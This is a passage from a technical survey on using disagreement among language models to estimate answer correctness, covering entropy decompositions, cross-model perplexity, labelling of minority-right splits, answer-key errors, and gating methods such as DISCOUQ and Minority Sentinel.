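In the first row, the models' average probability is 0.5 for each answer, so the total is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for disagreement. The second row has the same total but no disagreement, since both models give each answer a probability of 0.5. The disagreement term is also zero in the third row, even if B is the right answer and the models share an error.

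The fourth row shows a record with one answer per model and no probabilities. Individual uncertainty is then zero by construction, and the formula assigns all the vote entropy to disagreement. If two models are guessing and each answers once, they will differ half the time, and on those questions the record shows one bit of disagreement when the true value is zero. Separating individual uncertainty from disagreement therefore requires either the models' probabilities or several runs of each model, which means $mn$ responses for $m$ models and $n$ runs. Semantic entropy is the individual uncertainty term, as derived in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024).

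### One model or several, for the same number of samples

Hamidieh and colleagues' version of this split, introduced in the first section, needs only the generated texts. They average the similarity between pairs of replies instead of sorting replies into groups. One minus that average is the individual uncertainty if both replies come from the same model, and the total uncertainty if the second reply can come from any model in the set. Disagreement is again the total minus the individual uncertainty.

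They then compared ten replies from one model with two from each of five models, so the budget was the same. The five were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The ten tasks ranged from trivia to translation, and a larger Llama model judged which answers were correct. Averaged over the five models, the total across models had a higher AUROC than the single model's spread on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation, but it was small on GSM8K. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

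The mixed panel wasn't better for every use. When a system left the least certain fifth of the HotpotQA questions unanswered, its accuracy on the rest was 69.2 percent with the mixed panel and 66.2 percent with one model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 73.0 percent with the mixed panel and 75.0 percent with one model. The disagreement term alone did worse than the single model's spread on seven of the ten tasks, measured by the error rate averaged over all abstention levels. The sum of the two terms did best on all ten.

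Disagreement between models added the most information when a model's own replies were nearly identical. Among the 5 percent of answers where those replies varied least, wrong answers still showed clearly more disagreement with other models than right ones did. One way to reduce cost is to consult other models only when the first one is unsure. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this design to Xue and colleagues and to Chen and colleagues (both 2025), and object that it skips the cases where the first model is confidently wrong.

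### Scoring one model's answer with another

A cheaper design has the second model write nothing at all. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana give a second model, the verifier, the question together with the first model's answer. At each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), the verifier assigns a probability to every token that could have come next. One pass through the text yields all these probabilities, and they feed two scores. Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the verifier finds the actual tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

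$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr),$$

where $x$ is the question and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the CMP is 10. A CMP of 1 means that the verifier would have predicted every token with certainty. Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average entropy of the verifier's probabilities at the same positions. It measures how unsure the verifier is there, whichever token the first model chose. For an answer of a single token, it follows from the formula that CME doesn't depend on the answer at all, only on the question.

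Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, from Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters to Llama-3 with 8 billion, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. TriviaQA has factual questions, with or without a passage that contains the answer. On GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning. The table gives the mean AUROC over the pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five points higher than the first model's.

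| Benchmark | First model's own entropy | First model's own perplexity | CMP | CME | Compare with verifier's own answer | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.774 | 0.701 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 | 0.728 |

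CMP's clear success was on MMLU, where it reached 0.727 over all 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. The best pair on MMLU, OLMo-7B checked by the same-sized Qwen-7B, reached 0.896. CMP rose mainly when the first model was wrong and the verifier was right. With OLMo-7B checked by Llama-3-8B, CMP's average in that case was nine times its average over the other three outcomes, while OLMo's own entropy barely varied.

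Elsewhere the results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's own entropy beats both new scores. Letting the verifier answer and checking whether the answers match beats both scores on all four benchmarks, and by a wide margin on GSM8K. That margin is due in large part to strong verifiers. If its errors were independent of the first model's, a verifier that is right 90 percent of the time, as Qwen-7B is on GSM8K, would confirm 90 percent of right answers and contradict at least 90 percent of wrong ones. This alone would give an AUROC of at least 0.9.

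The reason to use CMP is therefore that it takes less computation. On GSM8K, the verifier would otherwise have to write up to 256 tokens per question, whereas CMP needs one pass over existing text. On MMLU, where an answer is one token, generating an answer takes about as much computation as scoring one, so the saving disappears. Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct takes about as much computation as CMP but worked poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 on the first three benchmarks.

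The table also compares one extra answer from another model, the verifier, with ten samples from the first model. The extra answer did better on three of the four benchmarks, but the verifiers were more accurate than the models they were paired with. In the seven pairs where the verifier's accuracy was only five to ten points higher, the extra answer did better in four and worse in three.

CMP fails in several recognisable situations:

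- **The two models share their gaps in knowledge.** On TriviaQA with a passage, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate (64 and 65 percent). With Qwen-7B as the verifier, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85.
- **The verifier expects other words.** A correct answer in an unexpected phrasing gets a high CMP. This may explain why CMP reached only 0.47 for OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B on TriviaQA with a passage, even though Qwen was 13 points more accurate. CME reached 0.84 on the same pair.
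- **The first model is nearly always wrong.** Gemma solved 5 percent of GSM8K, and CMP stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 with every verifier. Gorbett and Jana blame the lack of right answers to contrast with the wrong ones. But comparing Gemma's answers with Qwen-7B's own reached 0.96, so a second model could tell them apart, just not by token probabilities.

They did not test any pair with a less accurate verifier. Hamidieh and colleagues, however, found that replies from a model less than half the size of the first could still improve the AUROC. They used their own measure, which compares generated texts.

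### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Disagreement over a whole set of questions, rather than on a single answer, can sometimes estimate the error rate without an answer key. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and counted how often the two chose different labels for new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, networks trained on separate halves of the data had an average test error of 33.6 percent and disagreed on 34.8 percent of the images. When the two networks were trained on the same data in different orders, the average error was 33.5 percent and they disagreed on 30.2 percent of the images.

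Two networks' disagreement rate need not be close to their error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that the disagreement rate can range from zero, if both networks make identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never fail on the same image.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the networks' disagreement rate and error rate are equal on average if their votes are calibrated. Calibration means that when a share $q$ of all networks the training procedure could produce votes for a class, that class is correct with frequency $q$. Suppose there are two classes, and consider the images on which 80 percent of the networks vote for "cat". Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. By calibration, 80 percent of these images show cats, and a random network is wrong on those 20 percent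 of the time. On the other 20 percent of the images, it is wrong 80 percent of the time. Its average error is therefore also $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The two rates are equal at every vote share, so they are equal over the whole set.

If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a particular measure of the calibration error. This bound was loose in practice. It was 4 to 10 points, while the actual gaps were 1 to 3. The theory also describes an average over many networks, and it remains unexplained why the disagreement between a single pair is already so close to the error.

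Kirsch and Gal object that the condition is least reliable where it would be most useful. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds pictures from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was much worse on CINIC-10. Checking the condition on new data also requires correct labels, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

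The empirical pattern has held up better than its explanation. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Using networks pretrained on a large image collection, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement roughly equalled test error for most shifts between photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not for shifts from photos to cartoons or between photos and sketches.

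All this evidence comes from image classifiers that share one design or differ only moderately, and a panel of language models is a different case. Kohli's nine models, from the previous section, allow a rough check. On the 889 questions where at most two answers received votes, two models picked at random disagreed 26 percent of the time, while the average model was wrong at least 29 percent of the time. Disagreement therefore gave a usable rough estimate of the error rate, but an optimistic one, as correlated errors would produce. Vote share also overstated accuracy at every margin. For example, an eight-to-one majority has a vote share of 89 percent but was right on 79 percent of the questions.

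### Why the amount doesn't pick the answer

In the cat example, two networks disagree with probability 0.32 whether or not the image shows a cat. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is right. A six-to-three vote has 0.92 bits whether the six or the three are right, and the pair of models at 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.53 bits of disagreement whichever of them is mistaken. A calibrated vote share can show that the minority answer is right, say, at most 20 percent of the time, but it can't identify the questions where this happens. If only the votes are available, the best policy is therefore always to keep the majority answer.

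CMP has the same problem, even though it scores one particular answer. A high value shows only that the verifier would have written something else, not which of the two models is wrong.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that their disagreement term was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on datasets where choosing between models could raise accuracy more (a correlation of −0.72 across datasets). They measured this potential gain by comparing the accuracy of always picking a model that was right, where one existed, with that of using the best single model throughout. When models are good at different questions, wrong models often disagree with a right answer, and that disagreement counts against the answer in the score. Identifying when the minority is right requires features beyond the vote and examples with known answers.

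## Labelling which disagreements were informative

A predictor that recognises correct minorities has to learn from labelled past splits. An answer key marks each answer separately, so it doesn't label the split as a whole. How to label a split depends on the decision the predictor will support.

### Four labels for the same split

| Label | A split is positive if | Requires | What a predictor can learn |
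|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | the majority answer contradicts the key | recorded answers and the key | when to distrust the majority |
| Minority right | an outvoted answer matches the key | recorded answers and the key | when to replace the majority answer |
| Helpful dissent | reading the dissent turned a member's wrong answer into a right one | new runs with and without the dissent | which dissents are worth showing to other models |
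| Decisive dissenter | removing the dissenter would have changed the result | new runs without the dissenter | which models affect the outcome |

The majority-wrong label suits a confidence score better than a gate, because it is also positive when every answer is wrong and switching answers would gain nothing. The gate in He et al., which the next section covers, learns from the minority-right label instead. If a panel votes 5–2–2, that label must also identify the right answer, or a gate could learn to reject the majority without learning which alternative to choose.

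For helpful dissent, suppose that in the coat example A reads C's multiplication and changes its answer from 96 to 100 euros. C seems to deserve the credit, but A might have found the mistake on a second look anyway. Shu's judges changed about as many votes when the prompt merely asked them to look again as they did in a real debate. The label therefore depends on a difference between two probabilities:

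$$\Delta = P(\text{A right} \mid \text{A reads C's answer}) - P(\text{A right} \mid \text{A looks again without it}).$$

An ordinary debate record contains only the first situation. The second needs a counterfactual run, which repeats the episode with one thing changed.

The difference can also be negative, and a collector should keep those cases. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories of debate. In Hu and colleagues' theory, debate can beat the initial majority vote if at least one model starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, and some further conditions hold. In Choi and colleagues' theory, debate leaves expected correctness unchanged. If Choi and colleagues are right, helpful and harmful changes cancel out on average, so a collector who kept only the helpful ones would find many of them even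 in a debate with no overall benefit.

The decisive-dissenter label is useless for a blind vote because removing an outvoted answer never changes which answer has the most votes. Every dissenter, including C, would get a negative label. The label becomes meaningful when members read one another's answers, or when a final model reads them all and writes the result. A positive label shows only that the dissenter changed the result. To find out whether it helped, one has to check the results with and without the dissenter against the answer key.

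### What counterfactual runs cost

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a team of two agents using the change in the team's result when one agent is removed. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the result when the Solver answers alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have done as well without it. The Solver isn't given this kind of credit, because removing it would leave no final answer.

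In the main comparison, this credit beat a shared reward on MATH-500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. However, the method used extra runs and checks that the shared reward didn't. On AMC23, a much smaller test, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. Together, these results are weak evidence that the extra runs are worth doing.

Removing an agent also gives the remaining models an input they would never see in a normal run, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State*. The result therefore measures the value of the agent's presence, not of what it wrote. They prove that this shifts the credit of every message at that point by the same amount, and that more runs don't reduce the shift. The shift preserves the ranking of alternative messages but distorts comparisons between agents.

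Their own method replaces the message instead. It keeps the record up to that point, samples several alternative messages from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish several times after each. In the coat example, C would answer four times, and A and B would respond to each version. If they move to 100 after C's correct calculation but not after a version with a division error, the content of the message caused the change. The comparison is valid only if the record includes everything the later models read, such as tool results and stored memory.

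With $n$ alternatives, $c$ runs of each, and a variance of $\sigma^2$ in the result after a given message, the variance of one credit estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

For four alternatives with four runs each, this variance is $\sigma^2/3$. If the team is right half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.29, which is large for a credit between −1 and 1. Sixteen runs therefore give only a rough value for one message, but they are more useful for ranking. In a two-agent team, rankings from four runs per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with an independent ranking from 16 runs, while two 16-run rankings correlated at only 0.73. A network that Chen and colleagues trained on the same runs to predict the results reached a correlation of 0.29.

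Suppose a panel of three has 400 splits, and both majority members answer again four times with the dissent and four times without it. That takes 6,400 new responses, more than twice the 3,000 in the original record of 1,000 questions. For a member that is right half the time, the estimated difference on a single split has a standard error of 0.35. Averaging over 100 splits with the same feature reduces this sampling error to about 0.035. This many responses is therefore enough to estimate whether a type of dissent tends to help, but too few to label individual splits reliably.

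Training results are mixed. Chen and colleagues beat the stronger of two other methods by 8.28 points on MATH-500, averaged over five training runs. In *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains models for debate, removing the counterfactual part of the reward lowered accuracy, but the drop was within the noise of ten runs. Neither project trained a predictor for disagreements. Until someone does, it seems sensible to label all disagreements with the answer key and reserve counterfactual runs for a sample.

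### How a few wrong keys spoil many labels

"Minority right" labels that come from an answer key can have a much higher error rate than the key itself. In an invented set of 1,000 questions, a panel splits on 400, and the minority is right on 100 of those. The key is wrong on 30 questions. On 15 of these, the majority is right and the minority gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the other 15 errors neither add nor remove "minority right" labels, a program that uses the key will label 115 splits "minority right". Of those labels, 15 (13 percent) are false, although only 3 percent of the key's answers are wrong.

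The reason is selection. A split gets this label only if the majority contradicts the key, and that happens either because the majority is wrong or because the key is. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for such cases:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

$\pi$ is the share of all questions that have wrong keys, $c$ is the share of those that pass the selection, $f$ is the share of all questions that pass, and $\theta$ is the share of passing questions that have wrong keys. In the example, $\theta = 0.03 \times 0.5 / 0.115 = 0.13$.

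A gate that reproduced all 115 labels would gain 100 answers and lose 15, but it would appear to gain 115 and lose none. Test questions from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because their answer keys have the same kind of errors. The gate might also learn a pattern from the false labels, such as favouring a mistake that question writers tend to make. Better models make the problem worse. If they leave only 50 minority answers that are truly correct, and the 15 false ones remain, 23 percent of the labels are false.

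Guo measured the selection effect on 50,000 ImageNet photos, whose labels other researchers had checked by hand. Overall, 11.1 percent of the labels were wrong. Among the photos that one standard classifier got wrong, the share was 28 percent, and among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it was 61 percent. The effect on a panel's correct minorities should be weaker than in that last group, since at least one model agrees with the key. Careful selection by people may also counteract it. ImageNet-A, a published set of photos that classifiers got wrong, had about 10 percent wrong labels, and people had picked its photos for clarity after the screening. (The screening itself also differed from the others, so the hand-picking may not be the whole explanation.)

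*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrects part of a test in which language-model systems translate questions into database queries. On three questions, the system CHESS had been marked wrong and another, SFT CodeS-15B, had been marked right, and the correction reversed both marks. Using the old answer key to label disagreements between the two would have credited the wrong system all three times.

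Assuming that an answer key is 97 percent right may be optimistic for hard questions. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 percent. These figures include faulty questions as well as wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers may be well below 42 percent.

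In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard test. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the explanation), and couldn't settle 689. On questions whose wording or answer they changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent. Part of that rise is to be expected, because the reviewers had used disagreement between models and the answer key to find errors. Still, panels split most on hard questions, so a collector can't assume that the key's average error rate applies to the questions on which they split.

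### When neither side is right, or one is right by luck

Every answer in a split can be wrong, so it is better to record three outcomes: majority right, minority right, and no model right. In Kohli's data, the majority was wrong on about 251 splits, and no model was right on 22 of those. That task had only three possible answers. Open-ended tasks allow many more wrong answers, so the share could be much higher.

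The key also doesn't show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. C might have answered 100 euros because shops often use round prices. The split would get the same positive label as before, and a predictor would learn to treat a worthless argument as a sign of a correct answer. Even published solutions have this problem. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at the first stage, 59.6 percent of the answers were valid, but 65.9 percent of the explanations were invalid. At least a quarter of these questions therefore had a valid answer with an invalid explanation.

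One quick check is to change the numbers in the question and ask the dissenting model again. If C only guessed a round price, it will probably fail when the original price is 137 euros. For questions without numbers, someone has to read the reasoning for at least a sample of the positive splits.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Some disagreements can't be labelled by who was right, because the question itself is faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed questions from fifteen older tests. In the fourteen text-only tests, it removed 310 of 3,062 questions because they were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answer to just 26. Most of the faulty questions came from reading tests, where it is hard to list every acceptable answer. Checking only for wrong answers in the key would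 miss most of these problems.

Disagreement among people can help to find such questions, but some of it is error. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately, without seeing the original label or a model's answer, then discussed their differences and resolved nearly all of them. Most changes went in one direction, which suggests that one expert had often spotted a contradiction the other had missed. The few remaining differences may reflect real variation. *VariErr NLI* (2024) separates error from real variation by asking annotators to explain each label and then judge whether the explanations are valid, which lets them correct their mistakes.

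Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite several analyses that trace most disagreement between annotators to systematic causes such as ambiguity and context, not carelessness. They also tested whether models can predict how people will split on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot replies. Where people disagreed strongly, models trained with verifiable rewards predicted the split better than comparable models trained on human feedback in only 18 percent of comparisons. A panel of models trained with verifiable rewards may therefore be poor at detecting ambiguous questions.

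*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two ways to treat ambiguous questions. One is to discard them, and the other is to keep the spread of human answers or accept any answer with enough support. If 45 of 100 annotators choose the answer given by the minority of models and 40 choose the majority's, a plain label marks the minority as correct, whereas labels of 0.45 and 0.40 preserve how close the two answers are. Discarding the question is simpler and probably better if the gate has to pick a single answer anyway.

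Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that majority voting can discard the judgements of the most knowledgeable people, and that disagreement has value on objective tasks as well as subjective ones. An answer key decided by annotator vote can therefore contain the same error that a panel's gate should learn to correct.

### Too few positives, and labels that expire

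The invented set yields 100 true positives from 1,000 questions. Always keeping the majority answer would be right on 300 of the 400 splits, so a predictor that is 75 percent accurate may have learned nothing. Estimates for particular features are also rough. If a pattern occurs in 40 splits and the dissenter was right in 20 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 65 percent, which is too wide to show whether to replace the majority answer.

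Collecting 1,000 positives at this rate would take 10,000 questions. Harder questions may raise the rate, but their answer keys tend to be less reliable. Unreadable responses can also worsen the shortage. They removed most of the close votes from Shu's data.

The labels also depend on which models are on the panel. If a model that calculates correctly replaces B, the vote on the coat question becomes two to one for 100 euros, so the correct answer is no longer in the minority, although the key hasn't changed. Updating labels that come from the key takes little work. The new model answers the 1,000 questions once, and a program recomputes the labels from the saved answers.

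Counterfactual labels take more work to keep current, because they describe how particular models respond to particular messages. Chen and colleagues define credit relative to the version of the models that produced the runs, and resample it as training changes those models. Li and colleagues report that an agent's contribution on MATH-500 can vary substantially with model size, and that some Solvers did better without the Thinker.

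### Substitutes for an answer key

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without an answer key, for example by running code against tests or putting a solution back into an equation. But wrong code can pass incomplete tests, and most questions can't be checked this way. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs unusually strictly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses it for 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, which a model has to prove or disprove. Lean can confirm a proof of the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. AI systems wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors. Such problems also yield few labels. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of them, or about two problems, on a budget of 300 dollars per problem.

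Expert review can focus on the questions on which models disagree. In the invented example, experts would check 400 questions instead of 1,000 and could find all 15 false positives, along with any correct minority answers that a faulty key had marked wrong. They would miss errors on unanimous questions. Vendrow and colleagues instead inspected every question on which at least one model contradicted the key, which also catches questions on which all models agree on an answer that differs from the key. As they note, this still misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

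Reviewers shouldn't see the vote, since it could sway them. Models aren't yet a safe replacement for human reviewers, at least for images. On ImageNet-A, Guo's two model judges found wrong labels on 4 percent of the photos, while the human annotator found them on 10 percent.

A collector can also ask questions that nobody can answer yet, record how the models split, and label the split once the answer is known, so the models cannot have memorised it. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems have solved 17 of the Erdős problems since the benchmark began. As of 29 October 2026, the published training data of every model it had evaluated ended before the first of these solutions. A collector who had recorded a panel's guesses about whether each conjecture was true would now have 17 labelled questions. But the problems solved first are unlikely to be typical, and newer models may have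 replaced the panel by the time the labels arrive.

Forecasts of events resolve on a known date, but a single outcome doesn't show whose forecast was better. Suppose the majority gives an event an 80 percent chance, the dissenter gives it 40 percent, and it doesn't happen. The dissenter has the smaller squared error, 0.16 compared with 0.64. But even if 80 percent was the correct probability, the event would fail to happen one time in five. A "minority right" label on one forecast therefore partly reflects luck, and whoever collects the labels has to average the errors over many forecasts with similar features before crediting the dissenters.

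## Predicting who is right from the features of a disagreement

The idea of learning from past answers which member of a group to trust is older than language models. *META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2018) generated a pool of 100 weak classifiers (simple programs that sort inputs into categories) and trained a second classifier to predict whether each of them would be right about a new input. The second classifier used a member's record on the seven most similar past inputs, its record on inputs with a similar pattern of votes, and its confidence. Only members that it classified as competent could vote. It was trained only on inputs where less than 70 percent of the pool agreed, because selection matters most when the vote is close. Averaged over 30 data sets, a plain vote of the pool was right 79.5 percent of the time, and META-DES was right 82.9 percent of the time. A perfect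 selector, which finds a right member whenever there is one, would have reached 96.4 percent, so META-DES recovered about a fifth of the possible gain. *META-DES.Oracle* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) later tripled the number of feature sets to 15 because the results were still far from a perfect selector's.

Similar past inputs are easy to find for short rows of measurements but much harder to find for questions in prose. Two systems for language models instead use features of the disagreement. DISCOUQ estimates whether the majority is right, and Minority Sentinel decides whether to replace the majority's answer.

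### DISCOUQ: estimating whether the majority is right

Jiang's panel has five copies of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Each has its own role, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier, and answers without seeing the others' responses. The 2,750 questions come from four benchmarks: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), three subjects from MMLU, TruthfulQA, and ARC-Challenge (school science). The panel split on 1,624 of them. For each split, the same model then reads all five responses and judges:

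- how far the two sides cite the same evidence
- how much new information the minority brings in
- how sound the minority's argument is
- how confident the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides part early, midway or only at the conclusion

The first five judgements are numbers from 0 to 1, and the last becomes three yes-or-no indicators. Together with the vote share, that makes nine inputs $x_1, \dots, x_9$ for a logistic regression:

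$$P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_9x_9)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ so that the probabilities fit the known outcomes. Jiang used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the questions into five parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a regression trained on the other four.

The features are meant to separate splits that have the same vote. Among the closest StrategyQA splits, the majority was right on 60.3 percent of the 116 questions where both sides cited much the same evidence and diverged only at the end. Where the two sides shared little evidence, the majority was right on two of eight questions (25 percent), but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 65 percent.

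The table gives the AUROC on each benchmark. The reading model, again Qwen3.5-27B, reads the five responses in a single pass and writes its own answer and confidence.

| Benchmark | Vote share | Reading model | DISCOUQ | DISCOUQ, trained on the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.679 |
| MMLU | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
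| ARC-Challenge | 0.796 | 0.868 | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.802 |

DISCOUQ beat the reading model by about 0.05 on three benchmarks, but the gap between their averages is smaller because DISCOUQ lost by 0.10 on ARC-Challenge. DISCOUQ also lost to plain vote share on ARC-Challenge, though that could easily be chance. The panel was right on 96 percent of the questions there, which leaves only about 20 wrong answers to rank, and the 95 percent interval for DISCOUQ runs from 0.635 to 0.875.

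The case for DISCOUQ over the reading model is weaker than the averages suggest for other reasons too. On the closest splits, where the majority had at most three of the five votes, the reading model had the higher AUROC, 0.736 to 0.711. The reading model also chose its own answer, and Jiang scored its confidence against that answer instead of the majority's, so the two AUROCs are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the reading model was right at least 90 percent of the time, and the majority less than 90 percent. A system that may withhold answers but has to be right on 95 percent of those it gives could answer 91 percent of the MMLU questions with the reading model and 66 percent with DISCOUQ, though on TruthfulQA it could answer 71 percent with the reading model and 78 percent with DISCOUQ. The reading model was given only 1,200 characters of each response,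 and its reply was limited to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason.

DISCOUQ skips unanimous questions, so it needs only 1,624 extra model calls, compared with 2,750 for the reading model. By Jiang's count, it still uses about twice as many tokens per question.

### What the features add

DISCOUQ's clearest success appears to be calibration, but most of the improvement probably comes from fitting to labels. Its expected calibration error averages 0.036, compared with 0.084 for vote share and 0.098 for the reading model. Of the three, only DISCOUQ learned from labelled answers how often the majority is right. A variant of DISCOUQ that replaces the six judgements with distances between numerical representations of the five responses has a calibration error of 0.040, even though it ranks answers hardly better than vote share does, with an AUROC of 0.773. A logistic regression on vote share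 alone might therefore achieve much of the improvement.

The better evidence for the features is an ablation on StrategyQA, in which Jiang removed inputs and retrained the regression. With vote share as the only input, the AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.637. Removing only the judgement of how confident the majority sounds lowered the AUROC by 0.023, and removing only the complexity of the reasoning lowered it by 0.007. Removing only vote share also lowered it by just 0.007, but unanimous questions get fixed default values for the other features, so those features still indicate whether the panel split. Jiang also reports an AUROC of 0.59 on unanimous StrategyQA questions, which is hard to reconcile with these defaults because a regression that receives identical inputs for every question cannot rank them.

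Training on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth left the average unchanged, though on StrategyQA DISCOUQ lost about half of its lead over vote share. A small neural network that used all 17 features, including the distances, benefited from the larger training set. Its average rose from 0.781 to 0.824, the highest in the paper. So the patterns seem to carry over to new kinds of question, at least for the same panel.

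A change of panel had a larger effect. Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen copies with Llama-3.1-8B and tested the mixed panel on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and panel | Vote share | DISCOUQ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, one model | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.059 |
| StrategyQA, two models | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.012 |
| TruthfulQA, one model | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA, two models | 0.881 | 0.904 | 0.023 |

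With two models in the panel instead of one, the votes alone were more informative and the features added less. This result comes from a single pair of models, one much weaker than the other, but it suggests that a second model's vote provides some of the same information as the features do in a one-model panel.

### Minority Sentinel: deciding whether to overturn the majority

He and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own role. After two rounds of debate on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, the panel was still split two to one on 686, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. Far more splits remained than in Shu's debates, perhaps because the prompts told the models to change their answers only for a concrete logical reason.

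From each debate, He and colleagues extract 22 features. Ten describe behaviour, such as how often members changed position, whether the dissenter kept its answer through every round, which side kept adding new arguments, and how often members endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides without the answer key. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, notes whether the dissenter found an error, and counts members who switched without a real argument. The last four describe the votes. Two of those can't help predict who is right, because in a two-to-one split the margin is always one vote and the number of final answers is always two.

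The gate is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs add up, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It outputs a probability that the dissenter is right, and this probability has to exceed a threshold.

To score a gate, He and colleagues use net gain, the change in accuracy over all questions. If $R$ replacements turn a wrong result into a right one and $W$ do the reverse, then

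$$\text{net gain} = \frac{R - W}{N}.$$

$N$ counts every question, including the unanimous ones that the gate never touches. On 1,754 questions, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Right replacements | Wrong replacements | Flip precision | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Always replace | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 |
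| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 |
| Perfect gate | 175 | 0 | 100% | +10.0 |

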